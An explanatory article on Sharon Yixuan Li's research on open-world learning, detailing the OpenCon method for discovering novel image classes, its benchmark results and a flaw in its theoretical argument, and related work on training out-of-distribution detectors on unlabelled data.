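# Sharon Yixuan Li's work on open-world learning and novel class discovery

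## What should a model do when it meets a class it was never taught?

In machine learning, open-world learning deals with models that keep receiving inputs from new classes after training ends. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and those labels fix the answers it can give, but later inputs may not fit any of them. Researchers have worked both on detecting such inputs and on learning new classes from them. Sharon Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is known mainly for work on detection. In 2022 and 2023, Li's doctoral student Yiyou Sun led work with Li on learning new classes, which produced a training method called OpenCon and two theoretical papers.

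Li's usual example is medical. *Making AI safe and reliable* (Li, 2021), an essay for a general audience, describes a diagnostic system that has learned some diseases and then receives a patient with another, who may get the wrong treatment as a result. Such a system might learn from chest scans labelled pneumonia, tuberculosis or lung cancer. For each new scan, it computes three scores, turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and reports the disease with the highest probability. Given a scan from a COVID-19 patient in early 2020, it would still report one of those three diseases, and neural networks often assign a high probability to such wrong answers. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a set of workshop slides, shows a road scene in which a driving model labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence.

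Such systems are designed on the closed-world assumption that every input a model meets in use belongs to one of its training classes. In *Sharon Li*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Li describes it more broadly as the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Images from a new brand of scanner could violate this broader assumption even if they showed no new disease. The closed-world assumption does no harm in some settings. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, a doctoral thesis that Li supervised, gives the example of face recognition at border control, where developers can assume that every input is a face.

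### Four tasks that start from the same labels

Suppose the hospital also has an archive of scans that nobody has labelled. Four research tasks start with labelled examples of known classes, but they differ in what the archive contains and what the model must do.

| Task | Unlabelled training data | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | Known classes only | A known class for each input |
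| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | None in the standard form | "Known" or "unknown" for each input |
| Novel class discovery | Novel classes only | Groups that correspond to the new classes |
| Open-world semi-supervised learning | Known and novel classes mixed | A known class or a new group for each input |

Ordinary semi-supervised learning stays inside the closed world. The archive is extra practice material for the three diseases the model already has labels for.

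An OOD detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and labels the input "known" if the score is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and "unknown" otherwise. A hospital can then pass a scan labeled "unknown" to a doctor, as *Open-world Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), recommends. But the label doesn't show whether two patients with unknown scans have the same new disease or different ones.

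Novel class discovery supplies the missing grouping, but it assumes that somebody has already removed every scan of a known disease from the archive, which is rarely true. He, Liu and Han (2025) call this "a convenient but unrealistic setup" in their survey, *Category Discovery*. The labelled classes are still useful because they give an algorithm evidence about which kinds of difference separate classes. Zhu and colleagues point out that one without any labels cannot tell whether red flowers belong with red cars or with yellow flowers.

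Open-world semi-supervised learning allows the unlabeled data to contain both known and novel classes. The known classes $\mathcal{Y}_l$ are a subset of all the classes $\mathcal{Y}_{all}$ in the data, and the novel classes are the rest, $\mathcal{Y}_n = \mathcal{Y}_{all} \setminus \mathcal{Y}_l$. The model is given neither the novel classes nor their number. It has to separate known classes from novel ones and group the novel examples by class at the same time.

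This last task came from outside Li's group. Sun credits it to two 2022 papers, one by Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, whose method is called ORCA, and one by Vaze and colleagues, who introduced it as generalized category discovery (GCD). He and colleagues treat the two formulations as equivalent and call both GCD.

### How a model groups images, and how researchers score the groups

To group scans without labels, a model needs a measure of how alike two scans are. A neural network can provide one by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the image's position in a space with many dimensions. Similar images should land near each other. Researchers usually scale every embedding to length one, so that all the positions lie on the surface of a sphere. Similarity is then the dot product of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at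 right angles.

Contrastive learning trains the network to place images well. Each step takes one image, the anchor, pulls its embedding towards those of images that count as matches for it and pushes it away from the rest. Sun and Li (2022), in *OpenCon*, write the general form of the quantity that training makes small as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(x)|} \sum_{z^+ \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^+ / \tau)}{\sum_{z^- \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \exp(z \cdot z^- / \tau)}$$

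Here $z$ is the embedding of the anchor $x$, and $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains the embeddings of its matches. $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains every other embedding in the batch of training images, including the matches. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With $\tau = 0.5$, one match and one other image, the loss is about 0.18 if the anchor has similarity 0.9 to its match and 0.1 to the other image. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss rises to about 1.78, so training moves the embeddings towards the first arrangement.

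The formula does not define what counts as a match. In supervised contrastive learning, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, two images match if they have the same label. In SimCLR, the self-supervised version that Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, an image matches only an altered copy of itself, such as a cropped or recoloured one. Neither rule suits novel classes well. The supervised rule needs labels that do not exist, and the self-supervised rule pushes different images apart even when they are scans of the same new disease. OpenCon has the model guess labels for the new images and treats images with the same guessed label as matches.

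Groups have no names, so an evaluator must match them to the true classes before scoring them, a step that an ordinary classifier does not need. Suppose a model with no labels for foxes or owls sorts two images of each, putting the foxes in group 2 and the owls in group 1. The grouping is perfect, but an evaluator who had decided beforehand that group 1 means "fox" and group 2 means "owl" would mark all four images wrong. To compute clustering accuracy, the evaluator instead uses the true labels to find the one-to-one matching of groups to classes that gives the highest share of correct images, here 100%. If the model had put one owl in with the foxes, the better matching would get three images right and the reverse matching one, so the score would be 75%.

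Without the one-to-one condition, a model could score 100% by putting each image in its own group. With it, only two of those four groups can be matched to a class, so the score drops to 50%. That is also the lowest possible score for two groups and two classes, because the scores of the two possible matchings always add up to 100% and the higher one counts. A clustering accuracy therefore means little without the number of classes. A high score also doesn't mean the model can name what it has found. A person still has to look at the group and recognise that the images show owls.

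### Li's agenda and Sun's two steps

Li has publicly linked detection and learning since at least the 2021 essay on how AI systems could "know what they don't know" and also "learn new knowledge over time". Its stated goal is to move deep learning from a closed-world to an open-world setting, in which systems treat unknown situations with caution and then improve by learning from them. In the profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Li gives the unseen disease and the overconfident network as reasons for caring about existential safety. Li also names open-world deep learning as one of three current topics, alongside uncertainty estimation and its uses in healthcare and computer vision.

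The most detailed plan is in the project funded by Li's 2023 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award*, the project aims to make reliable decisions in the face of unknowns, to adapt faster by "learning to classify new concepts emerging in the wild" with as little human supervision as possible, and to understand how accuracy and safety change as a model runs for a long time. The adaptation goal is the closest to class discovery, but Li's plan has people give strategic input to guide the adaptation, whereas in class discovery people only label the known classes until the groups are ready.

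In two magazine articles, Li emphasises detecting unfamiliar data more than learning new classes from it, though both are part of the research programme. MIT Technology Review, which named Li its Innovator of the Year in 2023, quotes Li on the need for a model "that's able to identify what it doesn't know". In its own description of the approach, the magazine says such models should also adjust to unknown data on the fly. A year later, Li told L&S Magazine, a University of Wisconsin–Madison publication, that the central theme of the research had been getting models to abstain from a prediction when they encounter something new.

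Sun's thesis presents open-world machine learning as two "intertwined steps", OOD detection and what Sun calls open-world representation learning, with three chapters on each. The detection chapters work with a trained classifier. ReAct caps unusually high activations inside the network, DICE keeps only the weights that contribute most to an answer, and a third method measures the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among the training examples. The learning chapters train a network on a mix of labelled and unlabelled images.

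Sun distinguishes open-world representation learning from the task of Cao and Vaze by its aim, which is to learn good embeddings rather than to classify accurately. The distinction is weak. In the OpenCon paper, Sun and Li said that Vaze and colleagues also aimed for compact embeddings, but a year later, in the thesis, Sun described their aim as accuracy. Sun also uses accuracy to test whether the embeddings are good. It seems sensible to list OpenCon among the methods for generalized category discovery, as He and colleagues do.

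Zhu and colleagues divide the field into three stages instead of two. The model first rejects unknown inputs, which collect in a buffer. An algorithm then discovers the classes in the buffer, and the model learns them without retraining from scratch. In their driving example, a car slows down for an object that its model cannot classify, class discovery identifies the object, and the model learns to recognise it from a few samples while still recognising the classes it learned earlier.

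The last stage is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting. Training on new classes alone can severely reduce accuracy on the old ones, and the old training data may no longer be available because of storage limits or privacy. Sun's thesis covers rejection and discovery but leaves this stage to future work, proposing models that take in new classes "without forgetting existing knowledge". OpenCon avoids the problem by keeping the labelled images of the known classes in the training set throughout. However, it only shows how to learn new classes from one fixed collection of data, which falls short of the learning over time that Li's essay called for.

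### The group's direction since 2023

Sun defended the thesis in July 2023, and Li's description of the research has changed since. An earlier version of Li's University of Wisconsin-Madison homepage, with news up to December 2024, still listed "learning novel structures and categories" among its subjects, but listed large language models as the current emphasis. Li's current homepage, *Sharon Li*, with news up to April 2026, still includes out-of-distribution data and uncertainty but no longer mentions new categories. Its main topics are systems of interacting language models, the detection of hallucination and deception, and methods for training models after pretraining. The 2025 slides by Li and Zhu are closest to the older theme. They outline a plan for models whose "safety boundary", which separates what a model should handle from what it should not, adapts to a changing environment,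 though this need not involve any new class.

Recent papers fit the new description. ML Anthology's *Fang, Zhen*, an index page for one of Li's co-authors, lists two papers with Li from ICLR 2026, one on detecting hallucinations across subject areas and one on how transformers learn to associate tokens. The bibliography *Yixuan Li* includes October 2025 preprints on bias in debates between language models and on detecting distillation data from reasoning models. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* describes Li's project to attach formal confidence guarantees to the outputs of language models. Much of this work still addresses the limits of a model's knowledge, through abstaining and flagging.

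It is less clear whether the group has kept publishing on class discovery. The tables of methods in He and colleagues' survey extend into 2025. They include OpenCon and the two methods from the theoretical papers, NSCL and SORL, the latest of which is SORL, from NeurIPS 2023. The tables are not a full bibliography, so the group may have published later work that they omit. Work on the task has continued elsewhere, and in November 2026 *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extended it from still images to video.

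## How does OpenCon find new classes and learn them in one training run?

OpenCon learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. In each batch, it predicts which unlabelled images are new and which of the new ones belong together, then updates the network, treating these predictions as correct. GCD, the method of Vaze and colleagues, trains the embeddings first and clusters them afterwards, so its groups cannot improve the embeddings. ORCA also trains in a single run, but Sun and Li note that it has no step to separate known images from novel ones and that its loss for pairs of images uses no negative examples.

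### One batch, step by step

OpenCon keeps one prototype for every class, known or novel, and starts them all at random positions. Each training step takes labelled and unlabelled images, makes two altered copies of every image, and turns each copy into an embedding $\phi(x)$ of 128 numbers.

The next step is to set a threshold for novelty. OpenCon computes the cosine similarity between each labelled image and its nearest known prototype, and picks the threshold $\lambda$ so that 70% of the labelled images score above it. An unlabelled image counts as novel if its similarity to every known prototype $\mu_j$ is below the threshold:

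$$\mathcal{D}_n = \{x : \max_{j \in \mathcal{Y}_l} \mu_j \cdot \phi(x) < \lambda\}$$

This filter is coarse. By design, 30% of the labelled images fall below the threshold, so a similar share of the unlabelled images from known classes probably ends up in $\mathcal{D}_n$ by mistake. But novel-class accuracy drops by 2.4 points without the filter.

Each image in $\mathcal{D}_n$ then gets the class of its nearest prototype as a pseudo-label. The matches for an image are its own second copy and all other images in the batch's share of $\mathcal{D}_n$ that have the same pseudo-label. A loss called $\mathcal{L}_n$ compares these matches with everything else in that share. It is one of three parts of the full loss:

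$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OpenCon}} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_l + \mathcal{L}_u + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_n$$

All three losses use the general contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ given earlier. $\mathcal{L}_l$ applies the supervised matching rule to the labelled images, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ applies the self-supervised rule to all the unlabelled ones. Only $\mathcal{L}_n$ relies on guesses, and it gets the smallest weight. Sun and Li chose the weights without looking at the novel classes, by hiding the labels of half the known classes and tuning the method on those.

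A small penalty, which ORCA also uses, keeps the network from putting all the images into a few groups. It compares the share of images predicted for each class with the share expected in advance. The expected shares are easy to supply for a benchmark with classes of equal size, but a hospital would not know how common a new disease is in its archive.

After adjusting the network, OpenCon moves the prototypes. An embedding $z$ assigned to class $c$ pulls that class's prototype towards itself:

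$$\mu_c := \text{Normalize}(\gamma \mu_c + (1-\gamma) z)$$

The momentum $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the old position gets nine tenths of the weight, and "Normalize" scales the result back to length one. A labelled image moves the prototype of its true class, and an image in $\mathcal{D}_n$ moves the nearest novel prototype. Unlabelled images above the threshold are used only in $\mathcal{L}_u$ and don't move any prototype, because many of them come from novel classes that resemble a known one.

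### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The known prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the novel ones are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the threshold is 0.7.

An unlabelled image at $(0.8, 0.6)$ has similarity 0.8 to the first known prototype. That is above 0.7, so the image counts as known. Another image, at $(-0.8, -0.6)$, has similarities of $-0.8$ and $-0.6$ to the known prototypes and counts as novel. Its similarities to the novel prototypes are 0.8 and 0.6, so it joins $(-1,0)$. The update first gives

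$$0.9 \times (-1, 0) + 0.1 \times (-0.8, -0.6) = (-0.98, -0.06)$$

and dividing by the length of this vector, about 0.982, puts the prototype at about $(-0.998, -0.061)$. It has turned by 3.5 degrees towards an image that was 37 degrees away.

A third image, at $(-0.6, -0.8)$, belongs to the same new class as the second. The two are very close (similarity 0.96), but the third is nearer to the prototype at $(0,-1)$, so it gets the other pseudo-label and $\mathcal{L}_n$ pushes the two images apart. No true label exists to correct the mistake, so it lasts until the embeddings or prototypes shift enough for both images to have the same nearest prototype.

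In this two-dimensional example, every image lies within 45 degrees of some prototype, so an image that counts as novel is always nearest to a novel prototype. With 128 dimensions, an image can fall below the threshold and still be nearest to a known prototype. Under Sun and Li's formulas, such an image gets a known class as its pseudo-label but moves a novel prototype.

### The expectation-maximisation argument

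Sun and Li justify the pseudo-labels by comparing OpenCon with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for clustering unlabelled data. EM alternates between an expectation step, which assigns items to the current clusters, and a maximisation step, which adjusts the clusters to make the data as probable as possible under that assignment.

The argument assumes that the embeddings of each class scatter around its prototype according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The most probable class for an image is then the one with the nearest prototype, so giving out pseudo-labels is the expectation step. EM would normally keep a probability for every class, whereas OpenCon keeps only the top choice. With the assignments fixed, the maximisation step amounts to making this sum as large as possible:

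$$\sum_{c} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \phi(x) \cdot \mu_c$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of images assigned to class $c$. For a fixed network, the best prototype is the average embedding of those images, scaled to length one, and the moving average approximates it. For fixed prototypes, the network should move each embedding closer to its own prototype. To show that $\mathcal{L}_n$ does this, Sun and Li split the contrastive loss for one image into two terms:

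$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(x)|} \sum_{z^+ \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \frac{z \cdot z^+}{\tau}}_{\text{alignment}} + \underbrace{\log \sum_{z^- \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \exp\left(\frac{z \cdot z^-}{\tau}\right)}_{\text{separation}}$$

In the earlier example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the alignment term is $-1.80$ and the separation term is 1.98, which add up to the loss of 0.18. Reducing the alignment term pulls matched images together, which approximately carries out the maximisation step.

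The paper claims that minimising the loss "partially maximizes the likelihood", but the argument for this leaves out the separation term and the other two losses. The method needs the separation term because the alignment term alone would be smallest if the network gave every image the same embedding, which would make the groups useless. Ordinary EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one round to the next, but OpenCon does not inherit that guarantee because it adjusts the network to reduce all its losses together.

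The proof also treats as constant and close to 1 a factor that depends on the length of a cluster's average embedding. That length is near 1 only if the cluster is already tight. For two embeddings at right angles, the average has length 0.71. The approximation is therefore weakest early in training, when the prototypes are still near their random starting points. Even a perfect EM procedure would only find tight clusters, and the proof doesn't show that they correspond to real classes, so experiments have to establish that.

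### Results against ORCA and GCD

Sun and Li's main tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes from the larger ImageNet collection. In each, they treated half the classes as known and gave the model labels for half the images in those classes. All the other images went into the unlabelled pool, so two thirds of it came from novel classes. They started from pretrained networks called ResNets and retrained only the last block and a small added network that produces the embeddings. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

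| Method | ImageNet-100 overall | Novel | Known | CIFAR-100 overall | Novel | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 76.4 | 68.9 | 89.1 | 47.2 | 41.0 | 66.7 |
| GCD | 75.5 | 72.8 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 43.4 | 69.7 |
| OpenCon | 83.8 | 80.8 | 90.6 | 52.7 | 47.8 | 69.1 |

The abstract reports a gain of 11.9 points on novel classes over the "current best method", ORCA, which had a better overall score than GCD. GCD did better than ORCA on novel classes, where OpenCon leads it by 8.0 points. OpenCon is slightly behind GCD on known classes in both collections, so its whole improvement over GCD comes from the novel ones. Several other tables in the paper give 53.7% for CIFAR-100, a point above the five-run average. Li's group later beat OpenCon on CIFAR-100 with SORL, the method in Sun, Shi and Li (2023), *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*.

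In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the loss at a time. Without $\mathcal{L}_n$, overall accuracy on ImageNet-100 falls from 83.8% to 74.5%, and accuracy on novel classes falls from 80.8% to 70.7%. What remains is close to GCD's training recipe and scores about the same as GCD, so the pseudo-labels account for nearly all of OpenCon's advantage. But they depend heavily on the rest of the loss. Without $\mathcal{L}_u$, novel-class accuracy drops to 39.3%, perhaps because pseudo-labels from poor embeddings reinforce their own mistakes.

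OpenCon kept its lead when Sun and Li made the task harder. When only 10% of the known-class images in ImageNet-100 were labeled, it scored 75.4% overall, compared with 69.4% for GCD and 68.7% for ORCA. With only 10 known classes and 90 novel ones, OpenCon's score fell to 59.0%, and its lead over GCD shrank from 9.2 points to 5.7.

The largest test used ImageNet-1k, with 500 known and 500 novel classes. OpenCon scored 44.6% overall, GCD 35.8% and ORCA 17.6%. The overall score is safer to compare than the separate novel and known scores, because the three don't come from a single matching of groups to classes. Sun and Li match the groups again when they score the novel classes, so a group that stands for a known class can be counted a second time as a novel one. This is how ORCA's overall score can be lower than both its novel score (20.5%) and its known score (35.3%), which would be impossible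 with a single matching. OpenCon's scores of 42.5% on novel classes and 73.9% on known classes would average about 53% over the pool, well above its actual overall score. On ImageNet-100 the discrepancy is only about 0.3 points.

### When the number of classes is unknown

OpenCon takes the number of prototypes as an input. In the main tests, Sun and Li set it to the true number of classes, which nobody would know in practice. They also tried estimating it by clustering all the images into different numbers of clusters and choosing the number that grouped the labelled images best. For CIFAR-100, this gave 124 classes instead of 100. By the end of training, 109 of the prototypes still had images assigned to them. Overall accuracy was 53.7%, the same as in the matching run with the true number, and novel-class accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

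The final count hardly depends on the size of the overestimate. Starting with 130, 150 or 200 prototypes also led to a final count of 109. But all the starting numbers in this test were 100 or more. OpenCon can leave a prototype unused but cannot add one, so if the estimate is too low, some classes have to share a prototype. Sun and Li list the fixed number of prototypes as a limitation and suggest adjusting it during training.

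OpenNCD, the method introduced in *Open-world Semi-supervised Novel Class Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), instead starts with far more prototypes than classes and gradually merges those that match the same images. It estimated an average of 9.8 classes for CIFAR-10, which has ten, but that is a much easier case than a hundred classes. Estimates were still too high three years later. In *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the standard technique found 131 new bird species where there were 100, and 132 new car models where there were 98.

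### How realistic the tests are

The benchmark simplifies the task, partly by using a fixed unlabelled pool. Every novel class is present from the first batch, and the network can go through the same images more than a hundred times. A hospital's archive, by contrast, grows over time, and a new disease might first appear in a handful of scans. Some researchers now test methods on data that arrive gradually. In *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), the data arrive in one initial stage and five later ones. In one of these tests, the accuracy of k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, on new classes fell from 32.8% in the first of the later stages to 25.8% in the last.

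The novel classes also come from the same collection as the known ones, so they share its photographic style and its way of defining classes. Every image in the collection belongs to some class, whereas real archives contain damaged images, duplicates and one-off images. A method that assigns every image to its nearest prototype cannot exclude these from its groups.

Pretraining raises a harder problem, because the network may already have been trained on images of the "novel" classes. Sun and Li used the same pretrained ResNets as ORCA but do not specify the pretraining images. Even without labels, images of the novel classes could have taught the network to tell those classes apart.

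How much this matters depends on the network. Sun and Li also tested OpenCon with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, pretrained with a self-supervised method called DINO. K-means alone got 71.3% on the novel classes of ImageNet-100, more than ORCA or GCD, and OpenCon got 81.2%, so most of that performance was available without OpenCon's training. The ResNets seem to have had less of a head start. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied k-means to a pretrained ResNet and got only 41.6% on novel classes. Their network was smaller than the one Sun and Li used to get 80.8% with OpenCon on ImageNet-100, but the gap is so large that pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole result.

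### Results in 2025 and 2026

OpenCon's scores are no longer state of the art. The fairest comparison is with later methods that use the same DINO transformer on ImageNet-100, where OpenCon scored 84.0% overall. *Multi-Modal Representation Learning via Semi-Supervised Rate Reduction for Generalized Category Discovery* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists 86.8% for Hyp-SelEx, a 2025 method that measures distances in a curved space. This is a modest gain of 2.8 percentage points in three years.

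The larger gains came with CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text. He, Meng and colleagues use CLIP in their own method, SSR²-GCD. GET, which Wang and colleagues retested in October 2026, also uses it.

| Method | Pretrained network | ImageNet-100 overall | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCon (2022) | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| OpenCon (2022) | DINO transformer | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Hyp-SelEx (2025) | DINO transformer | 86.8 | 82.8 |
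| SSR²-GCD (2026) | CLIP | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| GET (2026 retest) | CLIP | 93.3 | 92.0 |

On ImageNet-1k, SSR²-GCD reached 66.7% overall, 22 points above OpenCon. SSR²-GCD's 86.4% on CIFAR-100 isn't directly comparable to OpenCon's 52.7%, because recent papers treat 80 of the 100 classes as known, while Sun and Li used 50.

It is doubtful whether the CLIP results still measure discovery. SSR²-GCD describes each image with tags from a prepared list. It follows an earlier method that built its list from ImageNet class names, so on ImageNet the list contains the names of the classes the model is supposed to discover. He, Meng and colleagues' system also scored 84.1% on CIFAR-100 without retraining CLIP, and learning better embeddings from the benchmark's own images added only 2.3 points.

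High scores on ImageNet-100 also don't carry over to classes that look alike. Wang and colleagues found that the usual scoring can hide mistakes, because the matching step may assign a group trained to represent a known class to a new one. They fixed the known groups to their own classes and matched only the rest. No score changed on ImageNet-100, but on Herbarium 19, a collection of pressed plant specimens, GET's accuracy on new classes fell from 41.1% to 17.1%, and another CLIP-based method lost 25.6 points. They then added two terms to the training loss, one to balance predictions between known and new classes and one to keep the new prototypes apart. With these terms, GET's accuracy on new plant classes was 43.9% under the stricter scoring.

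## Does recognising new inputs help a model learn from them, and the reverse?

Sun calls detection and learning intertwined, which could mean that detecting new inputs helps a model learn from them, or that learning from them improves detection. OpenCon's experiments test the first idea, because detection is one step of its training loop and can be switched off. The second idea has less direct support. Li's group has shown that unlabelled data containing new inputs can train a better detector, but those detectors don't learn the new classes.

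### What OpenCon gains from its filter

Sun and Li tested six settings of OpenCon's novelty threshold, which classed between 0% and 90% of the labelled images as known. At 0% the filter is off, so every unlabelled image counts as novel and the pseudo-label loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ applies to all of them. Accuracy on novel classes was 2.4 points lower at this setting than at the best one, 70%.

Removing $\mathcal{L}_n$ causes a much larger drop, of 10.1 points on ImageNet-100 and 5.6 on CIFAR-100. Sun and Li don't specify which dataset the 2.4 points come from, but on either one the filter accounts for less than half of what $\mathcal{L}_n$ adds. Most of the benefit comes from grouping images by pseudo-label, which works fairly well even without first filtering out the known images.

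One likely reason is that the pseudo-labels already separate many known images from novel ones. A pseudo-label can be a known class, so an image of a known class that stays in the pool can still be grouped with others of its class. There is also little to filter out, since only a third of the benchmark's unlabelled images come from known classes. The filter might matter more in a hospital archive with very few scans of a new disease, but Sun and Li's tests don't cover this case, because novel images made up more than half of the pool in all of them.

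### How often the filter is wrong

Sun and Li tested the filter on CIFAR-100, with 50 known and 50 novel classes, using two standard metrics. FPR95 is the share of novel images that pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known images pass. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen novel one. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 100%, while random guessing gives 95% and 50%.

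| Detection score | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58.9 | 86.0 |
| Energy | 57.1 | 87.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.6 | 88.7 |
| OpenCon's prototype similarity | 57.1 | 87.4 |

Energy combines the network's scores for all the known classes into one number. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average of a known class, allowing for how the class spreads out. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the others, but Sun and Li considered it too slow to compute during training. All four methods failed to detect more than half of the novel images, so the problem is not specific to prototypes.

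Suppose a pool contains 200 novel images and 100 known ones, the same proportions as in the benchmark. At the 95% threshold, 95 known images are judged known, but so are 114 novel ones. Most of the images judged known are therefore novel, while only five of the 91 images judged novel are actually known. OpenCon's own threshold of 70% catches more of the novel images, but about 30 known images are also judged novel.

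OpenCon excludes from prototype training the unlabelled images it classifies as known, because its detector cannot reliably identify the ones that really are known. To test this choice, Sun and Li gave these images pseudo-labels and trained on them together with the labelled images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.4% on known classes and from 48.7% to 46.4% on novel classes. With a perfect detector, the model could have used the images that really were known as extra training data, as ordinary semi-supervised learning does, but OpenCon has to give up most of that data.

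Sun and Li compared the four scores only on detection, so these tests don't show whether a better detector would help OpenCon learn. A useful experiment would be to tell OpenCon which unlabelled images are truly novel and measure how much its accuracy improves. This would give a rough upper limit on what detection can contribute.

### An error in the theoretical argument

In an appendix to the OpenCon paper, Sun and Li also give a theoretical reason why detection should help. They derive a lower bound on the average value of $\mathcal{L}_n$:

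$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_n] \geq \frac{1-\gamma}{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}^*_{sup}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability that two random draws belong to the same class, and $\tau$ is the temperature. $\mathcal{L}^*_{sup}$ reflects how well the classes' average embeddings separate them, and is close to $-1$ when the classes form tight, well-separated groups. The bound is therefore negative, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes it lower. Sun and Li argue that the filtered set has fewer hidden classes than the full pool, which makes two random draws less likely to share a class and lowers the bound.

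But having fewer classes normally makes a shared class more likely. With $K$ equally common classes, $\gamma = 1/K$, so going from 100 classes to 50 raises $\gamma$ from 1% to 2%. With OpenCon's temperature of 0.7 and $\mathcal{L}^*_{sup} = -1$, the bound rises from about $-1.414$ to $-1.400$. The classes in the benchmark's pool are not equally common, because the pool excludes the half of the known-class images that have labels. Even allowing for this, a perfect filter would raise $\gamma$ by a similar amount, from 1.1% to 2%.

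The conclusion could still hold if known classes were much more common than novel ones. Suppose one known disease makes up 90% of an archive and ten new diseases split the rest equally. Removing the known disease then lowers $\gamma$ from 81% to 10%. But this drop comes from removing a dominant class, not from having fewer classes, and OpenCon's benchmark has no dominant class.

Even a corrected argument would be weak, because a lower bound limits how small the loss can get but doesn't show how small training will make it. A smaller loss on a different set of images also doesn't imply better groups. The argument fails as printed, and Sun repeats it unchanged in the thesis. The case for detection in OpenCon therefore rests on the experiments, mainly the 2.4-point gain from the filter.

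### Training detectors on unlabelled data

For the reverse direction, Li's group has a series of papers on "wild" data, the unlabelled inputs that a model receives once it is in use. A hospital's archive of new scans would be one example. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, treat such data as a mixture of known and novel inputs:

$$P_{wild} = (1-\pi)\,P_{in} + \pi\,P_{out}$$

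Here $\pi$ is the share of wild inputs that are novel, and nobody has marked which ones they are. The method, WOODS, trains a network to minimise the number of wild inputs it accepts as known. The network may reject at most a small share $\alpha$ of known inputs, measured on the labelled data, and must still classify the labelled data accurately.

The first constraint makes this work. Suppose 10% of the wild inputs are novel and the detector accepts 95% of the known ones. The accepted known inputs then make up 85.5% of the mixture. If the detector accepts 90% of the mixture in total, the other 4.5 points must be novel inputs, so it accepts 45% of the novel inputs. The detector cannot reject many more known inputs without breaking the constraint, so it has to lower the total by rejecting novel ones.

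On CIFAR-100, WOODS's average FPR95 was 48.1 points lower than that of a strong detector trained only on labelled data. It was also 7.4 points lower than that of Outlier Exposure, a method that trains on a separate collection of outliers. But Katz-Samuels and colleagues' theoretical guarantee gets weaker as novel inputs become rarer. One of its error terms is divided by $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are novel, so the term is ten times as large at 1% as at 10%. The guarantee would therefore be weaker for a new disease, which would probably be rare at first.

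WOODS also has trouble with known classes that look different from the training images. A pneumonia scan from a new brand of scanner still shows pneumonia, but WOODS tries to reject as many wild inputs as it can and may reject this one too. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, add such inputs to the mixture as a third part:

$$P_{wild} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{in} + \pi_c\,P_{out}^{covariate} + \pi_s\,P_{out}^{semantic}$$

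The covariate part contains known classes under changed conditions, such as a car in the snow when the model was trained on sunny roads. The semantic part contains new classes, such as a deer. The method, SCONE, should classify the car correctly and reject the deer.

Like WOODS, SCONE detects new classes by their energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for class $j$ before it turns the scores into probabilities. In a two-class network, scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about $-5.0$, while two scores of $-3$ give about 2.3. Both methods reject inputs with energy above zero, but in WOODS the boundary can be right next to the labelled images. SCONE requires nearly all labelled images to have energy below a negative margin. Snowy cars have embeddings close to those of sunny cars, so their energy falls too, and they are more likely to be accepted as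 known.

SCONE raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images to 84.7%, from 52.8% with WOODS. The gain comes from recognising known classes under new conditions, not from learning new classes.

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) returns to a mixture of known and novel inputs. Its method, SAL, uses a filtering score to pick out candidate outliers from the wild data, then trains a classifier to tell them from the labelled images. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), summarises the main result, a proof that the filter separates the candidates with small error rates and that this leads to a guarantee for the final detector on new data.

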